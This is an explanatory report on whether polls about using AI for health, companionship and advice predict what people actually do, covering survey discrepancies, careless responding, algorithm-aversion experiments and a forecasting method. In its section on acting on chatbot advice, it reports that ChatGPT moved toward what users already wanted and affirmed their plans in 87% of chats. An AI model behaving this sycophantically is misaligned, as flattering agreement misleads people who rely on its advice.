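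A year later, use had risen sharply, according to NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps*. The biggest increases were among first-time users and adults aged 45 and over. In 2025, nearly three in ten adults in that age group had said they might use AI for health, a higher share than among adults as a whole.

That is encouraging for the survey question, but there is a simpler explanation. Older adults were less likely to have used AI for health in 2025, so more of them could still start. A forecaster could have made the same prediction by ignoring the "might" answers and assuming that older people would catch up with younger ones. Many older people also seemed unlikely to start, since about four in ten adults aged 60 and over had not used AI for health and did not plan to.

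The overall rise can't show how many of the "might" group started. If use rose by 12 points, half of the 24% could have started and nobody else, or a quarter of them could have started along with another 6% of all adults, who had been unsure or had no plans. "Might" would be a much more useful answer to a pollster in the first case than in the second. NORC would need to ask the same people twice to distinguish the two cases. "Might" also has no deadline, so someone who hasn't started after a year hasn't contradicted their answer.

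### Disapproval alongside use

In June 2026, more adults told Pew that chatbots do more to hurt people who use them for loneliness or depression than said they do more to help. The results by age suggest that this opinion was not a sign that few people would use chatbots for emotional support, or that those who did would soon stop. Among adults under 30, 49% said chatbots do more to hurt people who use them for loneliness and 41% said so for depression, while 23% said they do more to help in each case. Yet one in five adults under 30 used chatbots for emotional support in February, twice the share of all adults.

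Older adults used chatbots less but were not more opposed to them. At least four in ten adults 65 and over were not sure whether chatbots helped or hurt. Young people may have stronger opinions because they or their friends have used chatbots for health.

Pew's question was also about "people who use them", so respondents could easily think of someone more vulnerable than themselves. A student who asks a chatbot for advice after a break-up may sincerely believe that chatbots are bad for lonely people. The poll therefore doesn't show whether users thought their own use was harmful.

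Other questions show more directly that people can worry about AI and still use it. Kikuchi and colleagues divided adults by whether AI's growing role made them more concerned or more excited. Among the more concerned, 21% used chatbots for health, compared with 60% of the more excited.

Some people also shared medical information with AI tools despite worrying about privacy. KFF found that 77% of adults were concerned about the privacy of medical information that people give to these tools. But 13% of adults had entered personal medical information into one, and 65% of this group were concerned about its privacy, so about 8% of all adults had shared medical information despite their concern. In a survey of adults aged 50 and over from AARP's *AI & Health 50-Plus Consumer Pulse Series*, two in five of those who used AI had asked it a health question, while 69% were not comfortable sharing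 personal health information with an AI health tool.

Not all users trust AI's answers, either. KFF reports that 62% of people who had used AI for mental-health information trusted it to be reliable, compared with 16% of non-users. In Gallup's survey, about a third of recent health users distrusted what AI told them. Non-users who don't trust AI may still start using it. People who trust AI are more likely to try it, but trying it may also increase their trust, and a survey taken at one moment can't separate these effects.

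People's opinions about who should have access to mental-health chatbots differed from how people later used AI. In 2022, 46% of adults told Pew that only people who were also seeing a therapist should have access to these chatbots, and another 28% said nobody should. By 2026, most people who used AI for mental health had not followed up with a mental-health professional, though some may already have had a therapist.

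## Why do polls on AI companionship disagree so widely?

In polls of American adults, the share who say they use AI for company, friendship or romance ranges from 1% to nearly 30%, so someone checking an early forecast could find a later poll to support almost any verdict. The polls probably disagree because pollsters define companionship differently, some samples include careless or unusual respondents, use has grown, and stigma leads some users to hide their use.

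The lowest figure comes from a 2024 YouGov survey for the Institute for Family Studies, a group that promotes marriage and family life. *Artificial Intelligence and Relationships* (Wang and Toscano, 2024) reports that 1% of adults under 40 in it already had an AI friend. The highest figure comes from Vantage Point, a counselling service in Texas. According to Gizmodo's *Is Everyone Really Dating AI Chatbots?*, nearly 30% of its respondents reported at least one romantic relationship with an AI companion. The same article cites a survey by the dating company Match and the Kinsey Institute, in which 16% had interacted with AI as a romantic companion.

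Even two polls that used probability samples differ by a factor of four. AP-NORC (2025) found that 16% of adults used AI for companionship, while *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports 4% from a Pew survey seven months later. YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) reports 14%. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, classes 27% of internet-using adults as "AI companion users".

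Polls of young people vary too. *Secret Soulmates* (Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues, 2026) found that 15% of surveyed adults aged 18 to 30 who were dating, engaged or married said they often chatted with a romantic AI companion. It also cites a Gallup survey for the Walton Family Foundation, which found that 10% of people aged 18 to 28 used an AI girlfriend or boyfriend monthly. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) reports that 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion at least once.

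| Poll | Who answered | What counted | Time window | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Toscano, 2024 | 2,000 adults under 40, opt-in panel | Having an AI friend | Now | 1% |
| Wang and Toscano, 2024 | Those not married or cohabiting | Being open to an AI romantic partner | None | 7% |
| Match/Kinsey | Dating company's survey | Interacting with AI as a romantic companion | Ever | 16% |
| Vantage Point, 2025 | 1,012 adults, SurveyMonkey | "Intimate or romantic relationship" with AI | Ever | Nearly 30% |
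| Common Sense Media, 2025 | Ages 13–17 | Using an AI companion | Ever | 72% |
| Common Sense Media, 2025 | Ages 13–17 | Using one for social purposes | Ever | About a third |
| AP-NORC, July 2025 | 1,437 adults, probability sample | Using AI for companionship | Any frequency above "never" | 16% |
| Gottfried and colleagues, Feb 2026 | 5,119 adults, probability sample | Using chatbots for companionship | "Ever use" | 4% |
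| YouGov, April 2026 | 1,082 adult citizens, opt-in panel | Conversation for companionship | Ever | 14% |
| Imagining the Digital Future Center, May 2026 | 4,031 internet-using adults, online panel | Any of seven personal or social uses | Past six months | 27% |
| Gallup | Ages 18–28 | AI as a girlfriend or boyfriend | Past month | 10% |
| Willoughby and colleagues, 2026 | 2,431 partnered adults aged 18–30, online panels with quotas | "Often" chatting with a romantic AI companion | None | 15% |

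### What counts as companionship

Differences in definition explain more of the spread than anything else, because figures from a single survey can differ almost as much as figures from different surveys. The Elon researchers asked users of chatbots such as ChatGPT whether they had used AI for any of seven purposes, including amusement, in the past six months, and counted everyone who had used it for at least one. Multiplying each purpose's share by 27% converts it to a share of all internet-using adults.

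| Purpose | Share of "companion users" | Share of internet-using adults |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 66% | 18% |
| Advice on personal matters | 38% | 10% |
| Discussing feelings | 32% | 9% |
| Sharing thoughts and experiences | 29% | 8% |
| Company when lonely | 20% | 5% |
| Role-playing situations they might face | 17% | 5% |
| Romantic chat | 9% | 2% |

The same responses therefore yield 27% or 2%, depending on whether companionship means any of the seven purposes or only romance. Excluding only entertainment would give a figure between 10% and 27%, depending on how many people chose only entertainment. Newsday reported that the category included entertainment, but a headline about "companion users" leaves this out.

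Small differences in wording also matter. While 20% of these users said they had used AI for company when lonely, 38% agreed with the statement "I sometimes chat with AI just to feel less alone". These figures equal 5% and 10% of internet-using adults, although the two questions describe almost the same behaviour. Some people tend to agree with any survey statement, which may explain part of the difference.

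YouGov's April poll has a similar split. In that poll, 14% had talked to AI for companionship, but only 1% said they had formed a deep emotional bond with a chatbot companion, and 1% said they had been in a romantic relationship with one. YouGov also recruited the respondents for the Institute for Family Studies and Elon surveys. The three polls' main figures were still 1%, 14% and 27%, so the choice of panel can't be the main reason they differ.

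The 1% in the 2024 survey may be low partly because respondents could choose only one answer. "I already have an AI friend" was offered alongside "I have mixed feelings about it" and "I am not comfortable with the idea and prefer human relationships", so someone who confided in a chatbot every night but felt uneasy about it could truthfully have chosen any of the three.

Vantage Point's question was broader than its headline figure suggests. The Institute for Family Studies' *Nearly a third of Americans have had a ‘romantic relationship’* (2025) gives the wording as an "intimate or romantic relationship". It also reports that 54% had a relationship of some kind with AI, including treating it as a work colleague. The Independent reports that respondents described anything from casual sexual chat to a committed relationship. Gizmodo quoted one person who had sexual chats but did not consider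 them a relationship.

Although 72% of teenagers had used AI companions, only about a third had used them for social purposes, including role-play, romance, friendship, emotional support and practising conversation. Pew's figures, published seven months later, are lower, with 16% of teenagers using AI for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice (Silberling, 2026, *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support*).

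### Two random samples, 16% and 4%

AP-NORC and Pew both asked about "companionship", so they were nominally measuring the same thing. Their margins of error, 3.6 and 1.6 points, are much too small to explain the 12-point gap between their results. What each pollster asked or said before the question probably explains more of it.

Pew first asked whether people ever used a chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot. The 51% who said no weren't asked about companionship. AP-NORC asked everyone its companionship question, which referred to "artificial intelligence", a term that could include voice assistants. Pew found that 35% of adults own a smart speaker. Someone who talks to theirs for company might have said yes to AP-NORC but told Pew that they didn't use a chatbot.

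AP-NORC also asked how often people used AI for companionship, while Pew asked for a yes or no. Seven of AP-NORC's 16 percentage points came from people who chose "less often", the lowest frequency above "never". Some of them may have tried it once and would have said no to Pew. But the other nine points, more than double Pew's total, came from people who said they used AI for companionship at least several times a week.

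Some of AP-NORC's respondents may also have answered carelessly. The question was part of a grid covering eight uses, and for each use, including shopping, between 2% and 5% of respondents said they used AI "almost constantly". A few people may really do that, but others may have clicked down one column to finish the survey. AP-NORC removed 89 interviews for poor quality, but its rule on repeated answers caught only people who repeated their answers in every grid.

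The gap is as large among young adults. FOX 29's *Here's how Americans say they're using AI, according to poll* reports that about a quarter of AP-NORC's respondents under 30 had used AI for companionship, while Pew Research Center found 7%. In a Gallup survey, 10% of a similar age group said they had used AI as a girlfriend or boyfriend in the past month. Such use would presumably count as companionship, so Pew's figure should be at least as high as Gallup's. Sampling error could explain this smaller difference, since Pew's margin of error for adults under 30 is 4.3 points.

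### How careless answers inflate a rare behaviour

Suppose 2% of people have an AI companion, and 5% of respondents tick yes or no at random. The 95% who answer carefully contribute 0.95 × 2%, or 1.9 points. Half of the random 5% say yes, which adds 2.5 points. The poll result is 4.4%, more than double the true figure, and over half of the apparent users answered at random.

The same carelessness would barely change the result for a common behaviour. If 40% of people use AI to search for information, the poll would show 40.5%. A poll can therefore be accurate about AI use in general and badly wrong about AI partners, even though the same people answered both questions.

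The error from careless answers also depends on the number of answer options. If 5% of respondents click at random on a question with six options, they add about 0.8 points to each option. YouGov's question about having a romantic relationship with AI had six options, so careless answers could account for most of the 1% who said they already had one. People who always choose yes distort the results more than people who click at random. If 5% of respondents always choose yes, a true rate of 2% is measured as 6.9%. That share is plausible, since 7% of Mercer's unscreened opt-in sample said yes to most questions.

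Careless answers alone are unlikely to explain the highest figures. If the true rate were 2%, a yes/no question would produce a figure of nearly 30% only if more than half the sample answered at random, or more than a quarter said yes to everything. Vantage Point's loose definition and its sample probably both contributed.

YouGov's poll offers another reason to doubt the Vantage Point result. If 28% of adults had had a romance with AI, about four in five people with five close friends would have at least one friend who had, assuming those friends were typical. Only 3% of YouGov's respondents said a close friend had had such a relationship. Both figures could be right only if almost everyone who had such a relationship hid it from their close friends.

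Willoughby and colleagues included questions that told respondents which answer to select, checked for people who always chose the highest or lowest option, and used data from the survey company to flag possible bots. Their 15% is therefore hard to dismiss as noise. But it counts people who chose "often" on a four-point scale from "never" to "often", and the survey did not define "often". Willoughby's team assumes it means at least once a month, based on other surveys. Another 34% had at least experimented, which would mean that almost half of young adults in relationships had chatted with an AI romantic partner. That seems too high, given that only 7% of adults under 30 told Pew they used chatbots for companionship of any kind.

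### Growth and stigma

Companionship use has probably grown, but growth can't explain much of the disagreement between polls. Pew found in 2026 that 8% of chatbot users sought companionship. If that share had stayed constant since 2024, the rise in chatbot use from 33% to 49% of adults would have lifted companionship use only from 2.6% to 3.9% of adults. Many of the differences between polls are also the opposite of what growth would produce, because Vantage Point and AP-NORC published much higher figures in 2025 than Pew did in 2026.

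No pollster in the table has published the same companionship question twice. *Virtual Valentines?* (2025), from the Wheatley Institute at Brigham Young University, surveyed 3,000 people of all ages and found that nearly one in five adults had chatted with an AI romantic partner. The institute also helped to produce *Secret Soulmates* (2026), which put the figure at "almost half" but covered only young people in relationships. The difference between the two figures therefore doesn't by itself show that use has grown.

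Careless answers can also make growth look smaller than it is. If true use doubled from 2% to 4% while 5% of respondents kept answering at random, the poll's figure would rise from 4.4% to 6.3%, an increase of 43%.

Stigma lowers reported use, so it can't explain why some polls are so high. It could explain why Pew's figure is low, but only if three-quarters of users hid their use from Pew and admitted it to AP-NORC. That is unlikely, because most respondents in both surveys answered online.

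The word "companionship" may put some people off. In Pew's survey, 10% of adults said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice, compared with 4% for companionship. Some of the difference will come from people who asked for advice and did not want company. Others may have wanted company but preferred to call it support. A poll can't show how much of the gap is due to stigma and how much to the different meanings of the terms, because embarrassment affects which label people accept.

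Fear of judgement doesn't seem to keep many people away from chatbots in general. Among adults who don't use them, 3% told Pew that it was a major reason and 85% said it was not a reason. But companionship may well be more embarrassing than ordinary use, and people may be reluctant to admit that they care what others think.

### What secrecy from a partner implies

In *Secret Soulmates*, 30% of frequent users said their partner knew nothing about their use, 11% said their partner was somewhat aware and 14% said mostly aware. The partners of the remaining 45% presumably knew in full. Among those hiding their use, 69% said it was somewhat or extremely important that their partner not find out.

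The people who hid their use from their partners all admitted it to the survey. Answering a stranger's online questionnaire is less risky than telling a spouse, so someone can lie at home and still answer the survey honestly. Secrecy from partners is therefore weak evidence that people lie to pollsters.

The survey is also weak evidence that people don't hide their use. Only respondents who admitted using an AI companion could be asked about secrecy, so people who hid it from both their partner and the survey are missing from those results. Suppose that users whose partner knows nothing about it are half as likely as other users to admit their use in a survey, and that everyone else answers honestly. True frequent use would then be 19.5% rather than 15%, and the share of users whose partner knew nothing would be 46% rather than 30%.

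Careless answers would affect these figures too. Someone who ticked "often" by mistake has no AI companion for a partner to know about, so "my partner has no knowledge of this" would be a natural answer to the next question.

Some of the secrecy did not involve shame. Half of frequent users expected their partner to react positively, and another 16% expected a neutral reaction. Among people who were hiding their use, 69% wanted their partner not to find out. Willoughby and colleagues see a contradiction between this figure and the expected reactions, but the 69% does not cover all frequent users. If the people hiding their use were the 55% of frequent users who had not told their partner everything, the 69% amounts to about 38% of all frequent users, close to the 34% who expected neither a positive nor a neutral reaction. Many of the others who had not told their partner everything may just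 never have mentioned it. Forty-two per cent of frequent users said keeping their use secret took little or no effort.

Pollsters could ask respondents whether anyone else is in the room. If partnered people report less use of AI companions when their partner is nearby, some of them are probably hiding it. If they don't, they may be hiding it only from people outside the home.

### Did early openness predict use?

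The 2024 Institute for Family Studies survey is the earliest in the table to measure openness. In it, 10% of adults under 40 said they were open to having an AI friend, and 1% said they already had one. Whether the 10% figure was a good forecast depends on which later poll is taken as the measure of use.

Pew's February 2026 survey suggests that the openness figure overestimated adoption, since 7% of adults under 30 and 6% of those aged 30 to 49 used chatbots for companionship. Elon's survey suggests that the figure was almost exactly right. In that survey, 36% of adults aged 18 to 29 and 38% of those aged 30 to 49 were companion users, and 31% of companion users considered their chatbot a friend. If that 31% applied at every age, 11% to 12% of internet users under 50 had an AI friend. AP-NORC's figure of a quarter of adults under 30 would mean that the openness figure was much too low.

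None of these definitions matches the original, in which Wang and Toscano described a robot or virtual entity "designed to simulate human interaction and provide emotional support". Pew asked about chatbots that people mostly use for other things, and Elon's respondents could call ChatGPT a friend even if they had not been looking for one. The age groups also differ. Pew's result is probably the fairest comparison, because Pew used a probability sample and asked about companionship directly.

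The figures on AI romance can't be usefully compared. The 7% who were open to an AI romantic partner were neither married nor living with a partner, while *Secret Soulmates*, which found 15% regular use, surveyed only people in committed relationships. The two groups are mostly different people, overlapping only among those who were dating and living apart, so the figures don't show that 7% openness turned into 15% regular use.

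Wang and Toscano also found that 25% of young adults thought AI could replace real-life romance. Far fewer wanted an AI partner themselves. Treating the 25% as a forecast would confuse opinions about what might happen to other people with what respondents want for themselves.

### Becoming a companion user by accident

Someone may start using ChatGPT to write work emails. One evening they mention that a meeting went badly, and the chatbot replies sympathetically. The next day they tell it how the follow-up went. After a few months they talk to it most nights, although they have never installed a companion app and would have told a pollster they didn't want one.

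Several findings fit this pattern. Among companion users in Elon's survey, 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 64% had used Gemini. Only 8% had used Character.AI, the app whose chat logs showed far more companionship than users' stated purposes suggested. Only 19% had named their chatbot, and most called AI a tool when asked to describe their relationship with it. One said they used AI to vent suicidal feelings but felt no relationship with it. That person would probably answer no to "Do you have an AI companion?" even though they rely on a chatbot to share feelings that few people would tell a stranger.

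Even people who use AI for romance often do so through a general assistant. In *Secret Soulmates*, ChatGPT was the most common platform. Gizmodo cites an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, which found that only 6.5% had intended their connection to be romantic. Some of the others may have intended this too, because people posting on a forum may not say how a relationship began.

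Companionship use is also more common among people who use chatbots more. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) reports that 66% of daily chatbot users met Elon's definition, compared with 30% of those who used one a few times a year. This could be because general use leads to personal use, or because lonely people use chatbots more in the first place.

Drift is a particular problem for intention surveys, which ask whether people would choose a product that they may end up using without choosing it. In YouGov's April poll, 14% had not talked to AI for companionship but would consider it, and 69% had not and would not. If a quarter of the willing group starts, use rises by 3.5 points. It rises by another 3.5 points if one in 20 of the unwilling group drifts into it without wanting a companion.

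## Do people who say they prefer human advice still take advice from AI?

People who say they prefer human advice to AI advice may have access to only one of them, or may consult both. To find out how well the preference predicts behaviour, researchers have to watch people choose an adviser, or check whether they act on the advice. Psychologists were doing this before ChatGPT existed, with advice from statistical models instead of chatbots.

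### Experiments before chatbots

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) studied a real choice with money at stake. In three of their five experiments, participants predicted how well business students had done on their course. They could earn a bonus for accuracy, and chose whether it would depend on a statistical model's predictions or a person's. Before choosing, some participants saw how earlier predictions had turned out.

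The model was more accurate than the people in every experiment, but participants who had seen its results were less likely to bet on it than those who had not, even if they had watched it outperform a person. Seeing people make larger mistakes did not significantly reduce the share who bet on a person.

Participants' stated opinions were also a poor guide to their behavior. Most of those who said they were equally confident in the model and the person had bet on the person.

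Other researchers often cite this paper as evidence that people dislike algorithms. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, pointed out that its participants who had seen no results mostly chose the model. In their own experiments, they gave everyone the same advice but told some participants it came from an algorithm and others it came from people. They measured how far each participant's estimate moved towards the advice. Someone who guesses that a man weighs 150 pounds, hears an estimate of 163 and changes the guess to 156.5 has moved half of the way, so the weight on advice is 50%.

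| Task | Weight on "algorithm" advice | Weight on "human" advice |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing a man's weight from a photograph | 45% | 30% |
| Predicting songs' chart positions | 37% | 21% |
| Predicting romantic attraction | 38% | 26% |

In the first two tasks, accurate answers gave participants a chance to win $10, so they had money at stake when they changed an estimate. When Logg and her co-authors let another 52 people choose their adviser, 39 chose the algorithm over a fellow participant. Asked to predict the romantic attraction result, 119 researchers who study judgement wrongly expected, on average, that people would give more weight to human advice.

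The two sets of experiments compared algorithms with different alternatives. Dietvorst's participants mostly chose between a model and their own judgement, and many had seen the model fail. Most of Logg's participants chose between an algorithm and strangers' judgement, and the preference for algorithms weakened when the alternative was their own judgement. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, later found that people would use an imperfect algorithm in paid tasks if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. Chatbot users can always modify the advice they get by taking one suggestion and ignoring the rest.

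Evidence that people resist medical AI came mostly from hypothetical choices. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) argued that people prefer a human medical provider, based largely on choices in imagined situations. *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider* (Pezzo and Beckstead, 2020) re-analysed the 2019 data and found that this held only when the human and the AI had performed equally well in the past. When participants knew that the AI had the better record, they preferred the AI.

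If a poll doesn't mention accuracy, respondents have to guess whether the human or the AI gives better advice, and their guesses may change as AI improves. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people split about evenly in a simple choice between a human and an algorithm. Many moved towards the algorithm after learning something about it, but many others did not.

### Acting on a chatbot's advice

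In an early study of ChatGPT, 404 people compared its answers to social dilemmas with those of newspaper advice columnists, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT gives better advice*. They rated ChatGPT's answers as more balanced, empathetic and helpful, but said they would rather have a human adviser. Both results are opinions, since nobody had to act on the advice.

In July 2025, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues recruited 2,302 British adults for *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025) and assigned most of them to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships. A control group talked to it about hobbies. The researchers told participants that the adviser was an AI and that they should treat its advice with caution. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed its advice, compared with 59.5% of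 the control group.

Participants who described their problem as very severe were the least likely to follow the advice, but 62% of them still said they had. The stakes of the advice, such as how hard it would be to reverse, had no clear effect on whether people followed it.

These figures rely on participants' own reports, and some may have said yes because they thought the researchers wanted them to. Others might have done what the chatbot suggested anyway, such as raising a problem with their manager. The trial had no group that thought about the same problems without advice, so it can't show how many people acted because of the chatbot. People were somewhat more likely to follow advice that surprised them, which suggests that not all of them were carrying out existing plans.

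The trial also can't show whether people would have chosen AI over a human, because the researchers assigned everyone to a chatbot. To predict how many people will act on AI advice, a forecaster also needs to know how many will ask for it.

Participants' intention to follow the advice, recorded right after the conversation, strongly predicted whether they later said they had followed it. But they had just received specific advice on a problem they already had, whereas a healthy person answering a poll has to imagine both the problem and the advice.

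In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Before deciding, some discussed the choice in a live text chat, either with ChatGPT-5.5 or with another participant, while others received no advice.

Participants rated ChatGPT as much more trustworthy than the human advisers and its advice as more convincing, but this did not produce a similarly large difference in donations. The average donation was £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice. None of these differences was statistically significant, though a moderate effect is still possible because the margin of error on the gap between ChatGPT and no advice is nearly £6.

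One reason may be that both kinds of adviser recommended similar amounts, about £36 on average when they named a figure. When the researchers asked ChatGPT how it would divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, though, it moved towards what users already wanted and affirmed their plans in 87% of chats, compared with 47% for human advisers. People may trust an adviser partly because it agrees with them. If so, a high trust rating is weak evidence of how much the advice will change what they do.

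### Worrying about privacy and disclosing anyway

People's stated privacy concerns can be as hard to interpret as their stated preferences. For *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users, 82% of whom rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. Yet 47% said they discussed health and wellness with ChatGPT, 35.3% personal finances and 12.7% legal questions. So at least 29% both considered such conversations sensitive and discussed health and wellness in them.

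Concern may still reduce disclosure despite this overlap. The percentages correspond to 246 people who rated conversations as sensitive, 54 who didn't, and 141 who discussed health. If 108 of those 141 were concerned and 33 were not, then 44% of the concerned users would have discussed health, compared with 61% of the rest. Concerned users would be noticeably less likely to disclose, even though they made up more than three-quarters of those who did. Researchers have to compare the two groups' rates to measure how well concern predicts disclosure.

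The survey also covered only people who already used ChatGPT, so it can't show how many people never started using it because of their concern. Among users, what they share may also affect how concerned they are, because someone who has told ChatGPT about a diagnosis has good reason to call the conversation sensitive.

On average, respondents said they would not give a chatbot access to their search history, email or devices, even in return for a premium subscription worth $200 a month. The choice was hypothetical, and it involved handing over a whole archive at once, whereas people usually disclose things to a chatbot one question at a time. Someone who would never connect their email account might still paste in a letter from their landlord and ask what it means.

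People who call a conversation sensitive are judging how others should treat the information, and they can still share it themselves. Privacy concern may therefore predict whether someone refuses to grant a new permission better than it predicts what they type when they need an answer.

### What an intention score leaves out

In April and May 2025, Park, Brown and colleagues surveyed 651 American adults for *AI Chatbots or Human Therapists?* (2025). Participants rated how far they agreed that they intended to regularly use generative AI to support their mental health, and answered the same question about a human professional. They also rated the advantages and drawbacks of each. The table gives some of the average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100.

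| Rating | AI | Human therapist |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to use regularly | 36.6 | 58.5 |
| Emotional support | 53.2 | 74.7 |
| Accessibility | 82.7 | 52.6 |
| Affordability | 76.3 | 50.8 |

The 36.6 is an average level of agreement, so it doesn't mean that 36.6% of adults will use AI. The same average could come from everyone answering about 37, or from 37% answering 100 and the rest zero. People could also score high on both intentions, because Park and colleagues did not make them choose.

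Respondents did take some account of cost. Those who rated therapy about 30 points more affordable tended to score about seven points higher on intention to see a therapist, other ratings being equal. Those who rated AI as more affordable or accessible did not report a higher intention to use it. But affordability and accessibility could still affect how many people use AI. If a chatbot is free for everyone, its price can't explain why one person intends to use it and another doesn't, yet far fewer people might use it if it cost as much as therapy.

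Like Pew's 2022 question about mental-health chatbots, the intention questions left out a therapist's price, waiting time and availability. Suppose 1,000 people need support, and 600 of them would prefer a therapist while 400 would prefer a chatbot:

| Group | People | Use a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer a therapist and can see one soon | 300 | 90 |
| Prefer a therapist but can't see one soon | 300 | 120 |
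| Prefer a chatbot | 400 | 320 |
| Total | 1,000 | 530 |

In this invented example, 60% of people prefer a human, but 53% use a chatbot. Some who prefer a human use a chatbot because they can't get an appointment, and others use one between appointments. Nobody has changed their mind or answered dishonestly. If therapists became easier to see, chatbot use would fall without any change in preferences. Park and colleagues did not measure what their respondents later did, so we can't tell from their scores how often either kind of use occurs.

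### When a preference for humans predicts behaviour

A preference for human advice should predict behaviour best when people can get that advice without much extra cost or delay. The field experiment in *Directional AI Advice* (2026) comes close to this situation. Researchers offered a chatbot to a random subset of patients who were seeing physicians, and only 17% of that group used it. People in the British trial followed AI advice at far higher rates, but they had already talked to a chatbot at the researchers' request. Use may have been low because the patients had a doctor to ask, although some may have had no questions left.

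AI still influenced patients who had a doctor. Those with access to the chatbot were less satisfied overall and expressed less intention to follow medical advice. These averages include the 83% who never opened it. If the offer made no difference to them, the effects on those who used it were about six times as large as these averages. Polls that ask people to choose between a doctor and a chatbot miss patients who see the doctor but give the doctor's advice less weight after using the chatbot.

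Visible stakes should also make people more likely to act on a preference for humans, but the evidence is weaker. Dietvorst and Logg both rewarded accuracy but got opposite results. People in Dietvorst's experiments turned away from the model because they saw it make mistakes. In the British trial, most people followed the chatbot's advice even on severe problems.

Polls may also make the stakes clearer than they are in real life. Respondents asked about AI diagnosing cancer know that a mistake could do great harm. Someone with a headache doesn't know whether it is serious, and may ask a chatbot whether they need a doctor. They could be relying on AI to make that judgment even if they sincerely want a human to handle any serious problem.

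People who tell pollsters they prefer human advice, but have never asked a chatbot for any, may change their minds once they do. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) followed 992 people who discussed their relationships with a chatbot every day for five days. By the end, they were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert, and they reported being more receptive to its advice than on the first day. The study had no comparison group that went without AI. It also included only people who had agreed to all five days and completed them, so people who dislike the idea might react differently.

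## How should a forecaster discount a new poll?

A forecaster can work through a new poll in six steps:

1. Fix the outcome and how it will be measured.
2. Work out what kind of question the pollster asked.
3. Start from current use and its recent trend.
4. Apply separate rates to current users, people who say they will start and everyone else.
5. Correct for false answers only if the outcome is true use, not self-reported use.
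6. Widen the range for changes in the product and for the length of the forecast.

Suppose 16% of adults have used AI for mental-health information in the past year, another 14% say they would use it in the next year, and 70% say they would not. The 16% is KFF's figure for early 2026, and the other two are invented.

### Fixing the outcome

In May 2021, MaxR (2021) posted a question about romantic AI companions on Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. The question had a deadline of the start of 2025 and resolved as "Ambiguous" that February, so nobody could tell whose forecast had been right.

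A forecast has to specify which products count. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) analyses a survey of 467 American and British adults who used AI socially. About 75% named a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT as their companion, and 20% named a dedicated companion app. The sample was not random, but a forecast limited to companion apps would have left out most of these users.

The time window in the question can matter even more. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports that 33% of 2,028 British adults surveyed said they had turned to AI for company, social contact or emotional support at least once in the previous 12 months. Only 8% said they did so weekly and 4% daily.

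In the example, the forecaster is predicting the share of American adults who will tell KFF in early 2027 that they used AI for mental-health information or advice in the past year. The starting figure is 16%, from KFF's survey of 1,343 adults between 24 February and 2 March 2026. Sampling error alone is at least two points either way, so the true figure could easily be 14% or 18%.

### Classifying the question

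The 14% in the example are non-users who said yes to a question that specified a date, so a forecaster can apply a conversion rate to them. Many published figures can't be converted so directly. When a poll asks what people would want if they needed help, the forecaster first has to multiply the result by the share of people who will need it. Figures for how comfortable people are with AI shouldn't be converted at all.

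Questions that combine past and planned use, such as the one behind Labow's 21% for election information, are easy to discount wrongly because only the planned use needs discounting. If 8% had already used AI this way and 13% were planning to, halving only the 13% would give a forecast of 14.5%. Halving the full 21% would give 10.5%, which implies that only about a fifth of the planners followed through.

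### Starting from the trend

Without an earlier KFF figure for mental health, a forecaster has to use a trend from a related use of AI. KFF (2026) found that 29% of adults used AI chatbots for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. That is a rise of six percentage points a year, or about 31% a year compounded. Adding six points to the 16% gives a forecast of 22% a year later, and raising it by 31% gives 21%.

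A different survey would give a much higher forecast. EMARKETER's *Consumer use of AI for health questions doubles* reports that 32% of about 8,000 adults surveyed by Rock Health had used a chatbot for health information, twice the share a year earlier. If mental-health use also doubled, it would reach 32%.

Steep rises often slow. NORC found that the share of adults using AI in their personal lives rose from 49% in April 2025 to 58% in August and 62% in November. A forecaster in August who assumed no further growth would have been four points too low. Continuing the full trend would have given about 65%, and continuing half of it would have given 61%. This is only one case, and these errors are all close to the poll's sampling error, but the example is a reason not to extend a sharp rise in full.

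### Applying separate rates

The rates in this table are illustrative. No study has measured them for AI and mental health.

| Group | Share of adults | Share using AI next year | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI for this in the past year | 16% | 80% | 12.8 points |
| Say they would | 14% | 30% | 4.2 points |
| Say they would not | 70% | 5% | 3.5 points |
| Total | 100% | | 20.5% |

The forecast for self-reported use is 20.5%. Even if none of the people who said they would start did, use would rise slightly, to 16.3%, because the people who started after saying no would outnumber the users who stopped.

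Forecasters often forget that some people stop using AI. Someone who asked a chatbot about panic attacks last year may have no reason to ask again. NORC attributed the growth in AI use between April and August 2025 to people moving from no use to daily use, which would suggest that new users tend to stay. But the published shares would be the same if non-users had become occasional users while occasional users became daily ones.

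### Which rate matters most

In the next table, one rate changes at a time and the other two stay at their central values. The low and high rates are judgements about what is plausible.

| Rate | Low | Central | High | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current users who continue | 60% | 80% | 90% | 17.3% to 22.1% |
| "Would" who start | 15% | 30% | 50% | 18.4% to 23.3% |
| "Would not" who start | 2% | 5% | 12% | 18.4% to 25.4% |

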